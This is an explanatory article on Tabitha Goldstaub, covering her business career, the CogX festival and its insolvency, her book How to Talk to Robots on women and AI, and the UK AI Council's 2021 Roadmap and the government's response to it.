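# Tabitha Goldstaub on UK AI policy, skills and public engagement

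## Who is Tabitha Goldstaub, and how did she come to advise the UK government on AI?

Tabitha Goldstaub is a British technology entrepreneur who chaired the AI Council, the independent expert committee that advised the UK government on artificial intelligence from 2019 to 2023. She also co-founded CogX, a London festival about AI, and in 2020 published *How to Talk to Robots*, an introduction to AI for women. Her degree, from the University of the Arts London, is in advertising, not computer science, and she began her career distributing online video.

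Her views matter to UK AI policy mainly because of when she chaired the Council. Its AI Roadmap called for a national AI strategy in January 2021, and the government published one that September. It is hard to judge how far the Council's output reflects her own opinions, because its roughly twenty members published as a body. Her earlier career gives some idea of what she brought to the job and whom she already knew.

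### From online video to AI

Goldstaub's first job, according to Make It Your Business' 2017 profile *Tabitha Goldstaub*, was at t5m, an online television network where she became director of video syndication. She then helped to build Rightster with Charlie Muirhead, a serial founder of technology companies. Rightster placed other people's video on websites and YouTube channels and found ways to earn money from it. At various times she ran its fashion business, marketing and New York office, and she helped to organise early live streams from London Fashion Week.

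Several biographies get the date of Rightster's flotation wrong. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, and Bennett School's *Tabitha Goldstaub*, a University of Cambridge profile, both give "IPO 2011", but that is the year the company started. According to Rightster's stock exchange announcement, *First Day of Dealings* (2013), Muirhead founded the business in May 2011 and its shares began trading on 12 November 2013 on AIM, London's market for smaller companies. The sale of new shares raised about £20.4 million and valued Rightster, which then had about 200 staff, at roughly £69.8 million. The announcement names Muirhead as the only founder, whereas Goldstaub's biographies call her a co-founder. The difference may only reflect how loosely start-ups use that word.

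In 2015 the two of them started CognitionX, a business that sold advice about AI and ran a platform where companies could find specialists, who shared their knowledge for free or for a fee. *London: The AI Growth Capital of Europe* (Allott, Endsor and colleagues, 2018), a report CognitionX itself produced, describes the intended customers as organisations with no access to strategy consultants or advisory boards. The founders also promoted AI more broadly. After speaking to them for *Meet Charlie Muirhead and Tabitha Goldstaub from Cogx* (2017), an interviewer from the London business newspaper City AM came away with the message that Britain had to adapt to AI without delay.

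### The festival

CogX grew out of the company's efforts to bring people together around this subject. According to CogX's website, which Muirhead signs as chief executive, it began with a daily newsletter, weekly dinners and more than 100 small gatherings between 2015 and 2017. The first festival followed in June 2017. Muirhead writes that it aimed to be the Glastonbury of AI.

CognitionX's *CogX Announces HSBC as Headline Sponsor, Its New Home in King's Cross* (2019) gave the CogX festival's mission as bringing clarity to AI and other emerging technologies and speeding up their adoption. Goldstaub put more weight on ethics. In a press release from the Mayor of London, she welcomed the mayor, Sadiq Khan, to the festival and described those attending as committed to "making sure that AI is used ethically and responsibly" so that society could enjoy the full benefits. She did not present responsible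 use and rapid adoption as a trade-off.

Large companies paid for much of the festival. HSBC was the headline sponsor in 2019, and Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts, listed IBM, Microsoft and QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, as lead partners for 2020. Ticket sales also brought in money. People could apply for some free places at the 2020 festival. Senior executives, officials and academics could also apply for a premium pass to a separate summit under the Chatham House Rule, which bars anyone from quoting a speaker by name.

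The 2020 speakers also included people from outside the sponsors, such as Martha Spurrier, director of the civil liberties group Liberty, Michael Veale, who lectured on digital rights at University College London, and Roger Taylor, who chaired the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Kahn (2020) reported in the *Fortune* article *How do you move a technology conference with 30,000 attendees online?* that former US Secretary of State John Kerry gave the opening keynote and that Tony Blair also appeared on the programme.

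Most of the attendance figures come from the organisers, so they need some care. CogX reports 1,500 people in 2017 and 6,500 in 2018. For 2019, Kahn gives more than 20,000 attendees and 687 speakers, while *Cog X 2019*, a blog post by Holley (2019), a manager at a University of Bristol data institute, gives 15,000 and 500. Kahn's figures are probably the ones to use, because that account is more specific and agrees with the organisers' later total, though neither writer explains how attendance was counted.

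The pandemic then moved the festival online, so its attendance figures were no longer comparable with earlier ones. CogX claims 44,000 registrations for 2020, but registering for a video stream takes much less effort than travelling to King's Cross for three days. The figures differ most for 2023, when the festival filled the O2 arena and other London sites. CogX used a figure of 90,000 in a pitch to sponsors without explaining what it covered, but its page of highlights from the 2023 event gives a little over 27,000. The lower figure also comes from the organisers, but it refers to a specific festival that had already taken place.

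Goldstaub had already left CognitionX in 2022. The Bennett School biography, from around the time of her move to Cambridge, calls her a "friend" of CogX who was helping with its autumn event. The business was in difficulty by the time she left. Muirhead writes that revenue fell by more than 75% during the pandemic, and in May 2022 the tax authority, HMRC, asked the High Court to wind up CognitionX over an unpaid debt, according to The Gazette's *Petitions to Wind Up (Companies)* (2022). It is unclear whether she left before or after that petition.

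The troubles became public in October 2024, when Sifted's *CogX issued winding up petition by UK tax authority HMRC* (2024) reported a further tax petition and eight court orders since 2022 for CogX companies to pay creditors sums of £2,000 to £15,000. Five suppliers told Sifted they were still waiting to be paid. (Sifted disclosed that it runs a competing conference.) A CogX spokesperson apologised for the delays, blamed a failed attempt to expand after the pandemic, and promised payment once a funding round closed in November.

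On 10 December 2024, a court ordered that CognitionX be wound up (The Gazette, *Winding-Up Orders*, 2024). The company had been in a company voluntary arrangement, a formal deal under which a struggling firm repays its creditors over time. The insolvency practitioners supervising that deal had petitioned for the winding-up on 25 October (The Gazette, *Petitions to Wind Up (Companies)*, 2024).

In January 2026, Endole's *Cogx Events Limited* listed CognitionX Ltd and CogX Ltd as in liquidation, but CogX Events Ltd and CogX Festival Ltd as active. CogX Events' last accounts, for June 2023, showed only £967 in the bank against liabilities of £2.13 million. City AM's *Stephen Fry launches £100k lawsuit against tech conference over fall* reported in April 2026 that the actor was suing CogX Festival Ltd for £100,000, alleging negligence, after he fell from the stage in 2023.

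The CogX festival shrank to one-day summits in Los Angeles and London in 2024, each with about 2,000 people. CogX advertised another London event for 23 September 2025, but Muirhead's history of the business does not mention it, going straight from the 2024 summits to a 2026 relaunch. The relaunch plan consists of online shows, awards, help for start-ups and invitation-only discussions for 30 to 80 guests, with no large festival.

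### Into government

In the spring of 2018, CogX was growing fast and public bodies had begun to turn to CognitionX for help. Goldstaub led the team that wrote *London: The AI Growth Capital of Europe* for the Mayor's office, and is one of its seven named authors. Allott and colleagues counted more than 750 AI suppliers in the city and concluded that London led Europe. The report was a useful survey of a young industry, but its ranking of London deserves more caution than its count of suppliers. It was a report on London's strengths for a mayor who wanted to promote the city, written by a firm that earned its income from AI companies and included a description of its own services.

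The same month, June 2018, ministers announced that Goldstaub would chair a new AI Council and serve as the government's AI Business Champion. Their statement was headed *World-leading expert Demis Hassabis to advise new Government Office for Artificial Intelligence*, referring to the co-founder of DeepMind. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, became Skills Champion.

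In 2017 Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti reviewed the UK's AI industry for the government. They recommended, among other things, the council that Goldstaub would go on to lead, which was to bring together companies, researchers and officials to help the industry grow. That November the government set up the Office for AI as part of its Industrial Strategy. PublicTechnology's *Government names DeepMind chief as top AI adviser* explained that the unit was responsible for carrying out the AI Sector Deal of April 2018, a £1 billion package agreed with industry. The Sector Deal adopted the proposal for a council, and the Office for AI became the council's secretariat.

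We can only infer why ministers chose Goldstaub. They had researchers available, including Hall and Hassabis, but Goldstaub knew an unusually wide range of the people the Council needed to bring together and had practice explaining AI to people outside the field.

That would have fitted the job. The government's page on the committee, *AI Council*, sets out three areas of focus:

- public understanding of AI, including "tackling negative perceptions" so that businesses and society would have more confidence in it;
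- AI skills, including the diversity of the people who study and work in the field;
- ways of sharing data that are safe, fair, legal and ethical.

Goldstaub had already campaigned on two of these subjects. The wording of the first matters because improving the public's opinion of a technology is a different task from asking whether the public's worries are correct, and the Council had to do some of both. Its wider aims were similar: to support the growth of AI in the UK, promote its use, scan for new developments and advise on policy.

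The page lists nineteen members, including the chair. Six came from companies: Goldstaub and people from BT, Mastercard, DeepMind, the AI firm Faculty and the education company CENTURY Tech. Eight worked in universities or research institutes, including Hall, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence at Cambridge, and Sir Adrian Smith of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The other five included Rachel Dunscombe of the NHS Digital Academy, Sir Mark Walport, a former government chief scientific adviser, and Martin Tisné of Luminate, a philanthropic foundation that works on technology and human rights. No member was listed as affiliated with a trade union or consumer group.

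The Council had close ties to government and industry. Two cabinet ministers confirmed its members' appointments, and the government unit it advised also served as its secretariat. Several members worked for firms that stood to gain from wider use of AI. Goldstaub's company took sponsorship from technology companies, and while she chaired the Council she sat on the board of techUK, the industry's trade association. As a safeguard, the government had members speak as individuals, not for their employers. This made clear whose opinion a member was giving, but it could not remove the employer's interest in the outcome. Not all of Goldstaub's outside commitments favoured industry. She also chaired the advisory board of an Ada Lovelace Institute project on how data-driven systems affect health and social inequalities.

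The Council had little formal power. It was "non-statutory", meaning that no Act of Parliament had created it or given it any authority. It published reports, both on its own and with partners such as the Turing Institute, but it could not make rules or spend public money. Ministers had no legal duty to follow its advice and could close it without asking Parliament. It held its last meeting on 21 June 2023, after which the government invited its members to stay on as individual advisers.

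### Since CogX

Goldstaub had found other work before the Council ended. In 2022 she joined the board of Luminate, where Tisné, her colleague on the Council, already worked. She also became executive director of Innovate Cambridge, an initiative to strengthen the network of companies, investors and researchers around the city. She joined the board of the Cambridge Pledge too, which tries to connect the city's innovation to social equity. More recently she co-founded Lichen AI, whose software automates "requirements capture", the work of establishing what a system has to do before anyone builds it.

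The Women's Engineering Society gave Goldstaub its Amy Johnson Inspiration Award in October 2018 for promoting diversity in technology, and she received an MBE in the 2022 New Year Honours for services to the AI sector.

Her position in 2026 is a little unclear because institutions update their web pages unevenly. In August 2026, the heading of *Tabitha Goldstaub*, her profile at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), listed her as a non-executive director of Innovate Cambridge, but the text below still called her its executive director. The heading is more likely to be current, since CSaP had already listed the non-executive post in July 2025. The profile then introduced her first as a board member at the foundation Luminate. That line was gone from the heading a year later, but this doesn't establish that she has left the board.

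## What does she say women and the wider public should know about AI?

Goldstaub says AI is already part of daily life and can make existing inequalities worse, so people should learn enough about it to use it well and have some say in how it develops. She addresses this mostly to women, who she thinks have more to lose. She explains it most fully in *How to Talk to Robots*, which Fourth Estate, part of HarperCollins, published in October 2020.

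The book grew out of a talk in which Goldstaub warned an audience of creative women at Riposte magazine that AI threatened their jobs. HarperCollins' publicity director heard the talk and persuaded her to write a book, even though she is severely dyslexic. In Brummell's *Future force* (2021), a magazine interview, Goldstaub traced her worry to statistics from 2018. Brummell puts the figure at 1.5 million people in England at risk of losing their jobs to AI, 70 per cent of them women.

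The 70% figure looks like an Office for National Statistics estimate from March 2019, so someone has probably misremembered either the year or the statistic. It also counted jobs in which machines might take over some of the tasks, which doesn't mean people would lose those jobs. In Marie Claire's *What this trailblazing tech entrepreneur wants you to know about AI*, from early 2021, Goldstaub described a much smaller gap, with an 11% risk for women and 9% for men. Those percentages match the International Monetary Fund's *Gender, Technology, and the Future of Work* (2018), which covered 30 countries. Both estimates put women at greater risk, but a gap of two percentage points is less alarming than the 70% figure.

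### The argument of the book

Goldstaub begins with things her readers already do, such as using a Snapchat filter or watching what Netflix recommends. Her most developed example is Google Maps, which originally just gave directions. Google then added traffic, and later began asking passengers how busy their bus or Tube train was, so that the app could show others when they would probably have to stand. The app can also use entries in a person's Google calendar to mark the dentist's surgery on the map and suggest when to leave one meeting for the next. One evening it recorded where Goldstaub had parked. She found this "spooky" but was then grateful, because she always seems to forget.

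Some of these features depend on pooling data. Later in *How to Talk to Robots*, she explains that one person's data has little power until a company combines it with other people's to train a system about "people like you".

Goldstaub includes loans among the things AI systems will decide, and those decisions could do more harm than a warning about a crowded bus. AI learns from data that people supply, so it can pick up social norms that many people are "desperately trying to escape". One of her examples is a system that accepts the existing pay gap. If it had learned from past salaries, it could treat women's lower pay as correct and recommend paying them less. She fears that such bias could easily wipe out the progress women have made over the past century.

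Goldstaub wants AI to be "democratised not professionalised". She says women should get involved, though not necessarily as programmers. She expects AI companies to want language lovers to work on how a system speaks, historians and philosophers to supply context, and product managers to check that it works as intended.

The weakest step in this argument is the one from understanding AI to influencing it. Knowing how a recommendation system works may help someone resist it, but it gives her no say in how the company designs it. Goldstaub's partial answer is to encourage readers to join forces in grassroots groups, because a voice is louder "when it's representing more people", as Sayej (2021) reports in *6 Key Takeaways From the Book That Empowers Women in AI*. But even a large group needs someone with power, such as an employer or a regulator, to listen to it. The AI Council's Roadmap, published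 about ten weeks after the book, addressed that side of the problem by suggesting a new law.

### History, explanation and advice

The history chapter is a timeline of individuals, including many women whom other histories left out. Jean Bartik and Betty Snyder programmed ENIAC, an early electronic computer, after teaching themselves how to operate it. Grace Hopper helped to develop COBOL, one of the earliest programming languages. (In a passage that Sayej quotes, Goldstaub makes ENIAC 150 feet tall. It was about eight feet tall and 100 feet long.)

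Goldstaub warns that telling history as "a series of geniuses" hides the communities behind inventions and tends to erase women, particularly women of colour. Her own timeline still moves from one person to the next, so it changes who appears in the story more than how it is told. She also says she searched widely for other women, but the archives had never recorded many of them.

Goldstaub explains the technology by interviewing Karen Hao, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, whom she quotes at length. The views are Hao's, though Goldstaub clearly recommends them. Hao distinguishes artificial general intelligence, a machine that could learn, reason and act for itself, from the AI of 2020, which could perform only specific tasks such as ranking posts on Facebook. Hao thinks people overrate today's AI because popular culture confuses the two. She also points out that AI is software and a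 robot is hardware, and that many factory robots follow fixed rules without using AI.

Hao's account of what AI could do is now dated. A single language model now writes, translates and programs, so a reader who relied on the book would be more likely to underrate AI than overrate it. Her answer about depending too much on AI is less dated. She says algorithms push people to stay on social media and streaming platforms because the companies behind them want profits. Users can turn off some features, or deliberately watch very different videos to change what YouTube recommends.

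A long section of interviews with women follows. The interviewees include the novelist Jeanette Winterson, the mathematician Hannah Fry, the entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox, the anthropologist Beth Singler and the physicist Jess Wade. In a blog post, *How to Talk to Robots*, Singler (2020) credits Wade with the portraits of the interviewees.

The book ends with advice and a long list of further reading, podcasts and courses. Goldstaub gave a short version of the advice to Charlotte Metcalf of the magazine Country & Town House. In *Conversations at Scarfes Bar*, Metcalf reports that Goldstaub suggests switching on Siri or Alexa and getting used to talking to it, then joining or starting a local group and inviting an AI expert to speak.

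She also urges people to protect themselves, and says they have "a legal right to an explanation" and a right to know how much data platforms such as Facebook hold on them. People in the UK could demand their own data, but the right to an explanation was narrower than she implies. It mainly covered decisions that software made alone and that had serious effects, and lawyers disagreed about how much a company had to explain.

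Goldstaub's advice that people guard their data is in some tension with her advice that they start talking to Alexa. She recognises the general problem, since Sayej quotes her asking how women can talk to robots when they don't trust the companies that build them, but her practical tips don't really resolve it.

### Why "girls"?

The book's subtitle is *A Girls' Guide to a Future Dominated by AI*, but Goldstaub wrote it for adults as well as girls. In the first chapter she addresses nurses, bankers and people in the gig economy as well as schoolgirls choosing work experience. In its description of the book, Fourth Estate invites in readers "however it is that you identify with womanhood".

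The publisher may have considered a more neutral title. The bookseller Adlibris lists *How To Talk To Robots and Why You Should*, dated July 2020, with a subtitle that calls it a beginner's handbook and does not mention girls. Singler was using the "girl's guide" subtitle in the same month, so it is unclear which came first.

Goldstaub explained to interviewers why she wrote for women, but not why the cover uses the word "girls". The intended market may be part of the reason. She told Metcalf that HarperCollins had talked about selling the book in Topshop, a fashion chain popular with young women, and that this helped win her over. She told Brummell that she liked the idea of women carrying it in their bags as a handbook.

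The informal title probably reached some people who would otherwise never pick up a book about computing. But "Girls" can suggest that grown women need a simpler version of the subject, although most of what Hao explains would be just as new to a man who knew nothing about AI. The title also gives men, who by Goldstaub's account make most of the decisions about AI, less reason to read the book.

### How readers received it

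Much of the praise for the book comes from its publisher's page, which includes a favourable line from the Financial Times. Publishers choose which lines to print, so this is poor evidence of a reviewer's overall opinion. The magazine interviews are also warm, but they are profiles of the author. Sayej, writing on a technology company's blog, calls the book worthwhile and mostly summarises it.

On the book site Goodreads, 135 people have rated *How to Talk to Robots*. Of these, 85 gave it four or five stars out of five, and 13 gave it one or two. Several of the twenty written reviews come from people who had felt ignorant or nervous about AI and say the book helped, as Goldstaub hoped it would. One reader thought the history of women in computing justified the whole book.

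The interviews were the least popular part. Two reviewers found them repetitive, and three thought they would work better as audio or video. A computer science student was bored by the basic material, though she accepted that the book was not meant for her. Another reader had hoped for more social analysis. A Finnish reviewer liked the clear structure but sometimes wondered whether the subject was AI or women's rights. Another reviewer feared "vicious man hating" from the first pages but ended up recommending the book to the general public. Two reviewers, in May 2025 and January 2026, thought the book was or might be dated. These complaints are specific and mostly fair, though people who review books on Goodreads are not a cross-section of the public.

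### Biased data and diverse teams

Goldstaub warned about bias in AI well before the book. In May 2017 she told the Guardian that, looking at AI "with a feminist cap on", she could see that "the biases that already exist in society will be exacerbated or reinforced". In an Evening Standard interview that year she compared AI to a child that learns from what it hears. If you train it on racist and sexist information, she said, "you can't be surprised that it becomes racist and sexist".

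By 2021 she was combining this with a claim about who builds AI. She told Metcalf, "Tech teams are largely white males, so the data is skewed towards men." Her remark contains two ideas that need separate evidence: that biased data produces biased systems, and that more diverse teams would produce fairer ones.

*Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), by Bo Cowgill and colleagues, is the best direct test of both. About 400 AI engineers each wrote an algorithm to predict people's performance in mathematics, and the researchers checked 8.2 million predictions against the real results of about 20,000 people. They randomly chose which engineers got better training data, reminders about bias, technical guidance or different incentives.

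Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions, which supports what Goldstaub said in 2017. The researchers found no evidence that women, engineers from ethnic minorities, or engineers who showed little unconscious gender bias on a psychological test wrote less biased code. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups made the predictions more accurate. That is a good reason to want a mixed team, even if women are no better at spotting sexism.

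The experiment doesn't entirely refute Goldstaub, because the engineers worked alone on a task that someone else had set. In a company, people also decide what to build, which data to collect and whom to test the product on, and experience could matter more in those decisions. Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist, began studying face recognition after a program failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. In *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and were never above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini noticed a fault that the companies had missed or ignored, though one case can't show how often a more diverse team would have prevented it.

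Goldstaub's better argument for diversity may be about power. In the book she says that decisions about AI should not lie "in the hands of the few", and that men should not be the only ones making them. At the time, she said women made up 13 per cent of engineers and data scientists in the West. If AI affects everyone, it is unfair for such a narrow group to control it, whether or not a different group would write fairer code.

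She told Marie Claire that to change this, companies should hire diverse people at every level of their engineering teams and make sure women can thrive there. She also wanted schools and the media to stop presenting technology as something for men.

Her own practical work has focused more on starting businesses than on engineering. In 2016 she and Sharmadean Reid, whom she later interviewed for the book, founded Future Girl Corp, which ran free events for women who wanted to start companies. One was a twelve-hour business workshop for future female chief executives. Goldstaub gave a lecture on identifying a company's users. She also mentored young founders, including Zoe Partridge, who ran a fashion rental start-up. This work would do little directly to increase the number of women building AI systems, but it fits her view that the industry needs more than engineers.

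### Schools and television

Goldstaub wants schools to teach children about AI and is also keen on using AI to teach. She told Brummell that AI belongs in the curriculum so that children can ask questions and apply their reasoning to "an unknown future". She went further with Metcalf, saying "Forget learning about the Tudors!" She was presumably joking, since her book calls for historians to help build AI. Her serious point was that schools should teach children to think and to apply what they know.

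Her enthusiasm for AI as a teaching tool comes partly from her own experience. She uses software to help with her spelling and grammar, and told Marie Claire that tools which adapt to each pupil could help children who, like her, struggle with conventional teaching. In the book she imagines machines marking tests so that teachers have more time to plan lessons. She does not want them to replace teachers, because a machine "cannot understand the psychology of each young person in the room" as a skilled teacher can.

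In November 2021 Goldstaub chaired a discussion of AI education for the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a computing education charity that she also advised. It was part of a seminar series that the Foundation ran with the Alan Turing Institute. According to the Foundation's *Panel sessions*, the speakers included Chris Philp, then minister for technology and the digital economy in the government she advised. In her summary, *How do we develop AI education in schools?*, she writes that the session was meant to broaden the range of perspectives in the series. She was chairing and reporting the discussion, so the panellists' proposals are not evidence of her own views.

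She does not appear to have made any long public statement about public understanding of AI in 2025 or 2026. Her more recent work on the subject is in television and events. Her profile on Intro, a site where people pay for video calls with experts, says she is turning *How to Talk to Robots* into a reality television show. The *TV & Media* page of her website, How To Talk To Robots, lists a show called *The AI Team* as in development, with no broadcaster or date. It would present AI to Generation Z by having contestants or experts (the outline does not specify which) tackle real problems. She has also produced a two-day hackathon for the cosmetics company Trinny London, to encourage its use of AI, and advised on the children's series *Horrible Science*.

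## What did the AI Council's Roadmap ask for, and what came of it?

The government published the national AI strategy that the AI Council had asked for, but did less about the Council's more specific proposals. Ministers funded more postgraduate training, though much less than the Council wanted, and never introduced the Public Interest Data Bill it suggested. The government now offers free AI courses to millions of workers, but these came so much later that the Council may have had no influence on them.

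### Who wrote it

The UK AI Council's *AI Roadmap* came out on 6 January 2021. Members had begun work on a shared vision for AI in June 2020, according to the roadmap's slides. The report gives the views of the Council's twenty members and more than 100 other experts, 32 of whom it names. Those named include Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser. None of the 32 is listed as representing a trade union or consumer group.

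According to techUK's *AI Council publish AI Roadmap report*, over 450 people gave feedback. But that is the number who answered the Council's 2019 call to join its wider network, and it is unclear how many of them commented on the Roadmap.

The Roadmap has no named author, so we can't tell which parts Goldstaub wrote or argued for. Her only published comment from the time seems to be one quoted in *AI Council AI Roadmap* (2021), by the law firm Clifford Chance. She wanted more investment "where it is working" and long-term planning that "integrates ethics, security and social impacts". This is very close to the wording of the executive summary, so we learn little from it about her own priorities. Dame Wendy Hall was slightly more specific. In the University of Southampton's *Dame Wendy Hall welcomes new UK AI Council Roadmap* (2021), she singled out skills and diversity as the areas where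 the country must not slow down.

### Two messages and sixteen recommendations

The Council's two main messages were that the government should "double down" on its recent investment in AI and that it should plan for the next 10 to 50 years so that the country could adapt to disruption. Most of the recommendations follow from the first message. The Council wrote that it was pointing in new directions only in "a small number of important areas".

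It grouped the recommendations under four pillars:

- Research, development and innovation: steady public funding, a larger role for the Alan Turing Institute, and "moonshots", which are risky programmes built around one hard goal, such as AI that can explain its decisions.
- Skills and diversity: more postgraduate training, better data on who works in AI, and AI literacy for everyone.
- Data, infrastructure and public trust: safer ways to share data, standards for governing it, public scrutiny of automated decisions, and work with other countries.
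- National, cross-sector adoption: help for start-ups and for businesses buying AI, better purchasing by public bodies, and uses of AI in healthcare, defence and cutting carbon emissions.

The economic case rested on a 2017 estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could raise UK GDP by 10% in 2030. The Council also cited funding commitments by two rivals, Germany (€3.1 billion up to 2025) and France (€1.5 billion up to 2022).

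### A national strategy

Before the Council asked for a strategy, a House of Lords committee had called in December 2020 for a Cabinet committee whose first task would be to commission a five-year plan for AI. Ministers replied to the Lords the following February in the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), noting that the Lords' and the Council's reports had similar messages and that they were still considering the Council's recommendations.

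The government soon committed to a strategy. At a council meeting in March 2021, which Goldstaub chaired, Oliver Dowden, the culture and digital secretary, told members of the commitment and said they would play a leading role in informing the strategy (UK AI Council, *AI Council Meeting Minutes 11 March 2021*, 2021).

The Council's influence is hard to separate from that of the Lords, partly because the two overlapped. Ministers addressed their February reply to Lord Clement-Jones, who is also one of the 32 experts named in the Roadmap. The government also had other reasons to act. France and Germany had AI strategies, and Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, exaggerated in describing the UK as the only European country without one. The government would probably have produced some kind of strategy without the Roadmap, though perhaps later.

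There is better evidence that the Council influenced the strategy's contents. In the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (September 2021), ministers credited the Council with "a central role in gathering evidence", including through the Roadmap. They also used a survey that the Council had run with the Turing Institute, in which only 18% of respondents thought the existing workforce had enough training in AI. The government repeated the credit on its *AI Council* page in July 2023, when it closed the committee. The 2021 acknowledgement is stronger evidence because it is more specific and was made while the Council was still at work, whereas the 2023 one may partly have been a courtesy to departing advisers.

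In the strategy, ministers promised to "renew and strengthen" the Council so that it could guide the plan's delivery, but they closed it less than two years later. The strategy was meant to last ten years, but in January 2025 a new Labour government launched its own AI Opportunities Action Plan. A year later, the government had met 38 of that plan's 50 commitments, according to its progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). Vallance, now Lord Vallance, has since become chair of a new taskforce responsible for overall AI strategy, as the government announced in *AI to power change at the heart of government as Lord Vallance*. His return shows some continuity of people but isn't evidence that ministers still follow the Roadmap.

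### AI literacy and the online academy

The Council wanted every child to leave school with "a basic sense of how AI works". It mainly meant that pupils should be able to use AI products confidently, know which questions to ask about them, and recognise the risks, rather than learn coding or mathematics. Without that knowledge, the Council argued, hype or misplaced fear would lead people to miss out on useful applications and make poor decisions as consumers and citizens. Goldstaub's book makes much the same argument, though other Council members held similar views.

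The Council wanted schools to eventually teach AI as its own subject and within computer science, citizenship, geography and history, which it thought might take a decade. In the meantime, it wanted a deadline for training all teachers, and it wanted the National Centre for Computing Education, a government-funded body that supports computing teachers, to provide resources for every age group.

The Roadmap proposed an online academy for adults because people may work for more than fifty years after they leave education, and the skills that AI requires were new and still changing. The academy would start with basic courses, ideally leading to a qualification that employers recognised. It would also hold materials for teachers and support local discussions about the benefits and risks of new AI systems. The Council preferred a permanent institution to a single publicity campaign because public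 debate would need reliable information for years.

In 2021 the government adopted the aim but few of the details. Ministers promised to support the computing centre's AI programmes and improve careers advice, and offered adults free "Skills Bootcamps" of up to 16 weeks. The strategy's chapter on skills did not include an academy.

The nearest equivalent to the academy today is AI Skills Boost, a platform that offers free AI lessons. By January 2026 the UK Government and its industry partners had delivered more than a million courses, and they aim to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030. This is a far larger effort than anything that followed the Roadmap directly. But the first figure counts courses, not people, and ministers gave no figures for what anyone had learned. The scheme is also aimed at workers and relies on leading AI companies, whereas the Council wanted a trusted source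 for the whole public that would also cover the technology's shortcomings. Ministers present the scheme as part of the 2025 plan and do not mention the Council, so the resemblance may be a coincidence, since free online courses are a fairly obvious response to a skills shortage.

Schools have moved more slowly. In November 2025, after an independent review of the curriculum in England, the government said it would replace the computer science GCSE with a broader one in computing and explore a qualification in data science and AI for older pupils. Schools are due to start teaching the revised curriculum in 2028. The Council's guess of a decade may prove about right, although the review gave ministers a much more immediate reason to act than the 2021 Roadmap did.

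### More postgraduates, and a record of who they are

The Council thought unmet demand could justify five to ten times as many advanced training places as in Hall and Pesenti's 2017 review, though it did not show how it arrived at that multiple. It wanted the government to keep up the expansion for at least ten years. A long commitment would give employers a steady supply of recruits and reassure young people that the subject was worth choosing.

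The 2017 review had recommended 200 extra PhD places a year, so the Council's proposal implied between 1,000 and 2,000. The government was already spending up to £100 million on 1,000 PhDs over five years, according to the UK Government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021). In 2022 it announced another £117 million for the 16 centres that train these students, which kept the programme going at roughly the same size.

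The outcome on master's courses was closer to what the Roadmap asked for. Before the Roadmap, the government had announced 2,500 places on courses that let graduates of other subjects convert to AI or data science, with up to 1,000 scholarships for under-represented groups. After the strategy, it offered up to 2,000 more scholarships, according to the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2022), an update subtitled "AI Action Plan". The Council may well have helped win that extra money, since it had specifically asked ministers to scale up these courses.

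The Labour government's plan includes separate, newer schemes, such as Spärck AI scholarships for "hundreds" of master's students at nine universities, and the TechGrad programme, which could support up to 900 undergraduates a year.

The conversion courses also produced some of the best figures on diversity. More than 1,200 students enrolled in the first year. Over 40% were women, a quarter were black, 15% were disabled, and 70% were on courses based outside London and the South East. These figures are encouraging for an industry in which 53% of firms had no women among their AI staff, according to a survey the government published in 2021. But they cover only enrolment, and the strategy does not report how many students went on to work in AI.

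The Council wanted to close that kind of gap by "forensically tracking" diversity across the field. It argued that a wider mix of people would ask important research questions that others missed and build technology that served more of the public. With regular data, the government could see which schemes were working and decide where to spend. The model for this tracking was the National Cyber Security Centre's 2020 report on the cyber security workforce.

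The 2021 survey gave the government a baseline for tracking, but neither the strategy's list of key actions nor the 2022 update included a plan to repeat its measurements. Ministers mostly chose to continue existing scholarships. Some organisations collected their own figures. The Alan Turing Institute's *EDI Annual Report* (2023), for example, covers its staff, fellows and applicants, but one institute's data can't show what is happening in the industry.

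*AI Opportunities Action Plan a summary*, from BCS, the professional body for computing, notes that in 2025 the government agreed with a recommendation to widen the pool of people entering AI. A year later, the skills section of the government's progress report gave totals for courses and scholarships but not how many went to women or ethnic minorities. So the most practical part of the Council's diversity proposal, also one of the cheapest, seems to have had little effect.

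### The Public Interest Data Bill

The Council believed that people would not widely accept AI unless they could trust the systems governing it, and that existing law had a gap. Data protection law mostly gives rights to individuals, such as the right to refuse consent, but technology companies make their money from data about large groups. If enough of your neighbours share their data, a company can make a good guess about you even if you have shared nothing, so your own right to refuse doesn't help much.

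The UK AI Council suggested that a Public Interest Data Bill could add three things:

- clear information about automated decisions, including the purpose of an algorithm and the data behind it;
- a right for the public to give meaningful input, for instance when an organisation assesses an algorithm's likely effects;
- the power to enforce sanctions.

Each part depends on the others. People can't comment usefully on a system they know nothing about, and a company can ignore their comments if no regulator can punish it.

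The Council offered the Bill as an example of what the government might do, so Inside Privacy's description of the Council as "calling for" it is a little too strong. The Council left the Bill out of its sixteen recommendations, and the matching one mentions only "public scrutiny". The idea probably came from Martin Tisné, not Goldstaub. The Roadmap's footnote cites *The Data Delusion*, a 2020 paper in which Tisné argued that protecting individuals' data is not enough when the harm is collective. Goldstaub made a related point about pooled data in her book, but she does not appear to have campaigned for the Bill publicly.

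No government has introduced it. The most progress was on transparency. In the strategy, ministers promised to work towards a common standard for public bodies to explain the algorithms they use. The Cabinet Office published one and had finished the first pilots by July 2022. In 2024 the government made the standard compulsory for its own departments, through policy rather than law. It does not apply to private companies. The Council can claim only part of the credit, because the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, another government advisory body, had recommended compulsory transparency for the public sector in November 2020.

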